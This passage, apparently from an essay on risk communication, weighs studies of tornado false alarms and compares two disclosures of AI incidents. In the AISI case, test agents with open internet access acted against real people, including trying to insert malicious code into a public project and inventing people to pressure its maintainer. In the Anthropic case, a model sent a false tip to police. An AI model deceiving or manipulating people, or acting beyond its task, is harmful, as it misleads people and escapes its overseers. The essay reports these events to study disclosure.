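The most worrying evidence comes from deaths and injuries. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. Deaths are a better measure than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may differ in ways the analysis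 missed, and the study did not observe whether people there had stopped taking shelter.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took shelter or how common they thought false alarms were. People generally believed the warnings were more accurate than they are. Residents who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. These results rely on people's own accounts, and some may have said they took shelter when they did not.

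In 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the area later that season. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in residents' decisions about Fran, as Dillon recounts. That was a single false alarm, though, and a long series of them might have had more effect.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a forecasting program that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. This suggests that an agency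 can do more to keep people following its advice by giving a probability than by withholding a few doubtful warnings.

These studies suggest that a few false alarms do little damage, while a high rate of them over many years may do some. Even a small loss of response can matter. Suppose eight tornadoes strike a region in a year, forecasters warn of five, and 60% of people respond to each warning. If forecasters issue warnings more readily, they catch six of the eight, but the additional false alarms reduce the response to 50%. With 100 people in each tornado's path, 300 take shelter over the year in either case (5 × 60 or 6 × 50), so the extra false alarms cancel the benefit of the extra warning. Simmons and Sutter similarly concluded from data on actual casualties that forecasters could not save lives simply by accepting more false alarms in return for catching more tornadoes.

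Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to warnings about AI. People may be less forgiving of a false alarm about AI, because delaying a model or patching a hospital's computers can be a much greater burden than going to the basement for half an hour. Unlike taking shelter from a tornado, repairing a flaw can also prevent the attack itself, so a good warning about AI may look like a false alarm because of the preparedness paradox. An agency could publish a list of its past warnings, with what people did in response and which ones it now thinks were mistaken.

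### Admitting a failure

In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had to explain its own failure. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was testing seven AI models on simulated computer networks. The models had open internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were switched off. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the test runs within about an hour.

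The institute reviewed 122 runs and found that AI agents had acted against real people and organizations in 10 of them. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but a human reviewer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

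The report was public by August 5, when the software developer Willison (2026) linked to it, so the institute published within eight days of noticing the problem. It had told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, before publishing. It also admitted that faulty instructions made some of the tasks look impossible to solve as intended, that nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents, and that, on the risk of open internet access, it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough." It promised tighter controls and said it planned an outside review by the evaluation group METR. In October, AISI (2026) published posts on its security changes and on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

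The report also contains some self-praise. The institute called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover." That is true, but its own choices had made the behaviour possible, and the agents had been active for three days before anyone noticed. The institute was more careful in describing the near miss, writing that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and had depended on human vigilance. In the terms of Tinsley and colleagues' research, this presents the event as a disaster that almost happened, and the institute also explained what stopped it.

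Anthropic's disclosure that autumn went less smoothly. On October 9 it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, for example, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

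The police objected to the total time taken to detect and report the tip, so their complaint doesn't mean that Anthropic knew about the tip for two months and kept quiet. An institution that wants to be believed should publish the dates of both detection and reporting, so that people can distinguish poor monitoring from a lack of candor. The institute published both dates, so outsiders can tell that it was quick.

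These two cases are examples of prompt and late disclosure, but they don't prove that either affected trust, because nobody appears to have measured public trust in the institute or in Anthropic before and after. The cases also differ in more than timing. One involves a government body and the other a company, and a false tip in a murder case may anger people more than a rejected change to some software. A survey experiment could isolate the effect of timing. Researchers would describe the same incident to everyone, tell randomly chosen groups that the institution had reported it after a week or after two months, and then ask how much they trusted the institution's other claims.

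### A statement written twice

Suppose a national cybersecurity agency has helped to stop an attack. Its press office might write:

> Our experts have stopped an AI-powered attack on the nation's hospitals, saving thousands of lives. This success proves that our safeguards work.

The same agency, with the same invented facts, could write this instead:

> A patch probably kept criminals from shutting down appointment software at 7 to 42 hospitals. The criminals used an AI model to write a program that attacks the software, which is used by 212 hospitals. On March 2 the program reached one hospital, and it failed only because the server happened to be off for maintenance. The hospital reported the attack that day, but we did not read the report until March 5. Our staff now check for such reports every day. We ran the program on copies of the software, and it worked in 14 of 20 trials. We showed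 the flaw to the software's maker, whose staff had not found it. The maker released a patch on March 9, and 190 hospitals have installed it. Sixty of the 212 hospitals already had barriers that would have stopped the program without the patch. Our estimate covers the period to June 30. For the low figure, we assumed that the criminals would have attacked 10 of the hospitals without barriers, the number on a target list we obtained. For the high figure, we assumed 60, the number a similar group attacked last year. We cannot say how many patients would have been harmed. Hospitals are recording attempts to use the flaw, and we will publish the count in July. If fewer than 10 hospitals have recorded an attempt by June 30, our estimate was probably too high. We have written to each hospital that still needs the patch, naming the hospital and the server in the subject line.

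The range comes from multiplying the program's success rate in the trials by the number of hospitals attacked (0.7 × 10 = 7 and 0.7 × 60 = 42). Some of the changes are based on experiments and others on judgment.

| Change | Reason for it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| States what the patch saved | Bechtel and Mannino and Weller and Jamieson found that information about the benefits of prevention raises support | Survey experiments |
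| Describes the lucky escape on March 2 and drops the boast that safeguards work | Tinsley and colleagues found that people take more precautions after a disaster that "almost happened" | Experiments, many with hypothetical dangers |
| Gives a numerical range | Van der Bles and colleagues found that ranges cost little trust | Experiments, but with narrower ranges |
| Names the hospital and server in the subject line | Nobel and Hiscox doubled clicks by naming the suburb | Field experiment, but on clicks only |
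| Reports the trials and the target list | Outsiders can ask to examine them | Judgment |
| Mentions the 60 hospitals with other barriers | Without this, the agency would take credit for harm that the barriers would have stopped | Judgment |
| Says what would show the estimate to be wrong | Batteux and colleagues found that certainty costs trust when conflicting evidence appears | Mostly judgment, since they did not test such a promise |
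| Admits the three-day delay | The institute's and Anthropic's disclosures suggest that delays can become the story | Judgment |

The promised count is an imperfect test because criminals who hear about the patch may not attempt an attack. A low count would therefore weaken the estimate without refuting it, while a high count would be strong evidence that the danger was real.

Few people will read all of the longer statement, and journalists tend to drop qualifications, as they did with Anthropic's report on biological misuse. The first sentence therefore has to be accurate by itself, which is why it includes "probably" and the range. In a short broadcast, the agency would have to rely on that sentence and put the rest online.

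The boast may still win more support at first, as the persuasive message about nuclear power did. An agency could test this before its next such statement by showing each version to a random half of a sample and asking how much they trust the agency and how they would divide a budget. It could then tell everyone that the count of attempts had turned out to be low, and ask again. Groups of about 870 people, the size Bechtel and Mannino used, would probably be enough to detect a budget effect half as large as the one they found. The results would show whether the boast wins more money at first but loses more trust after the bad news.
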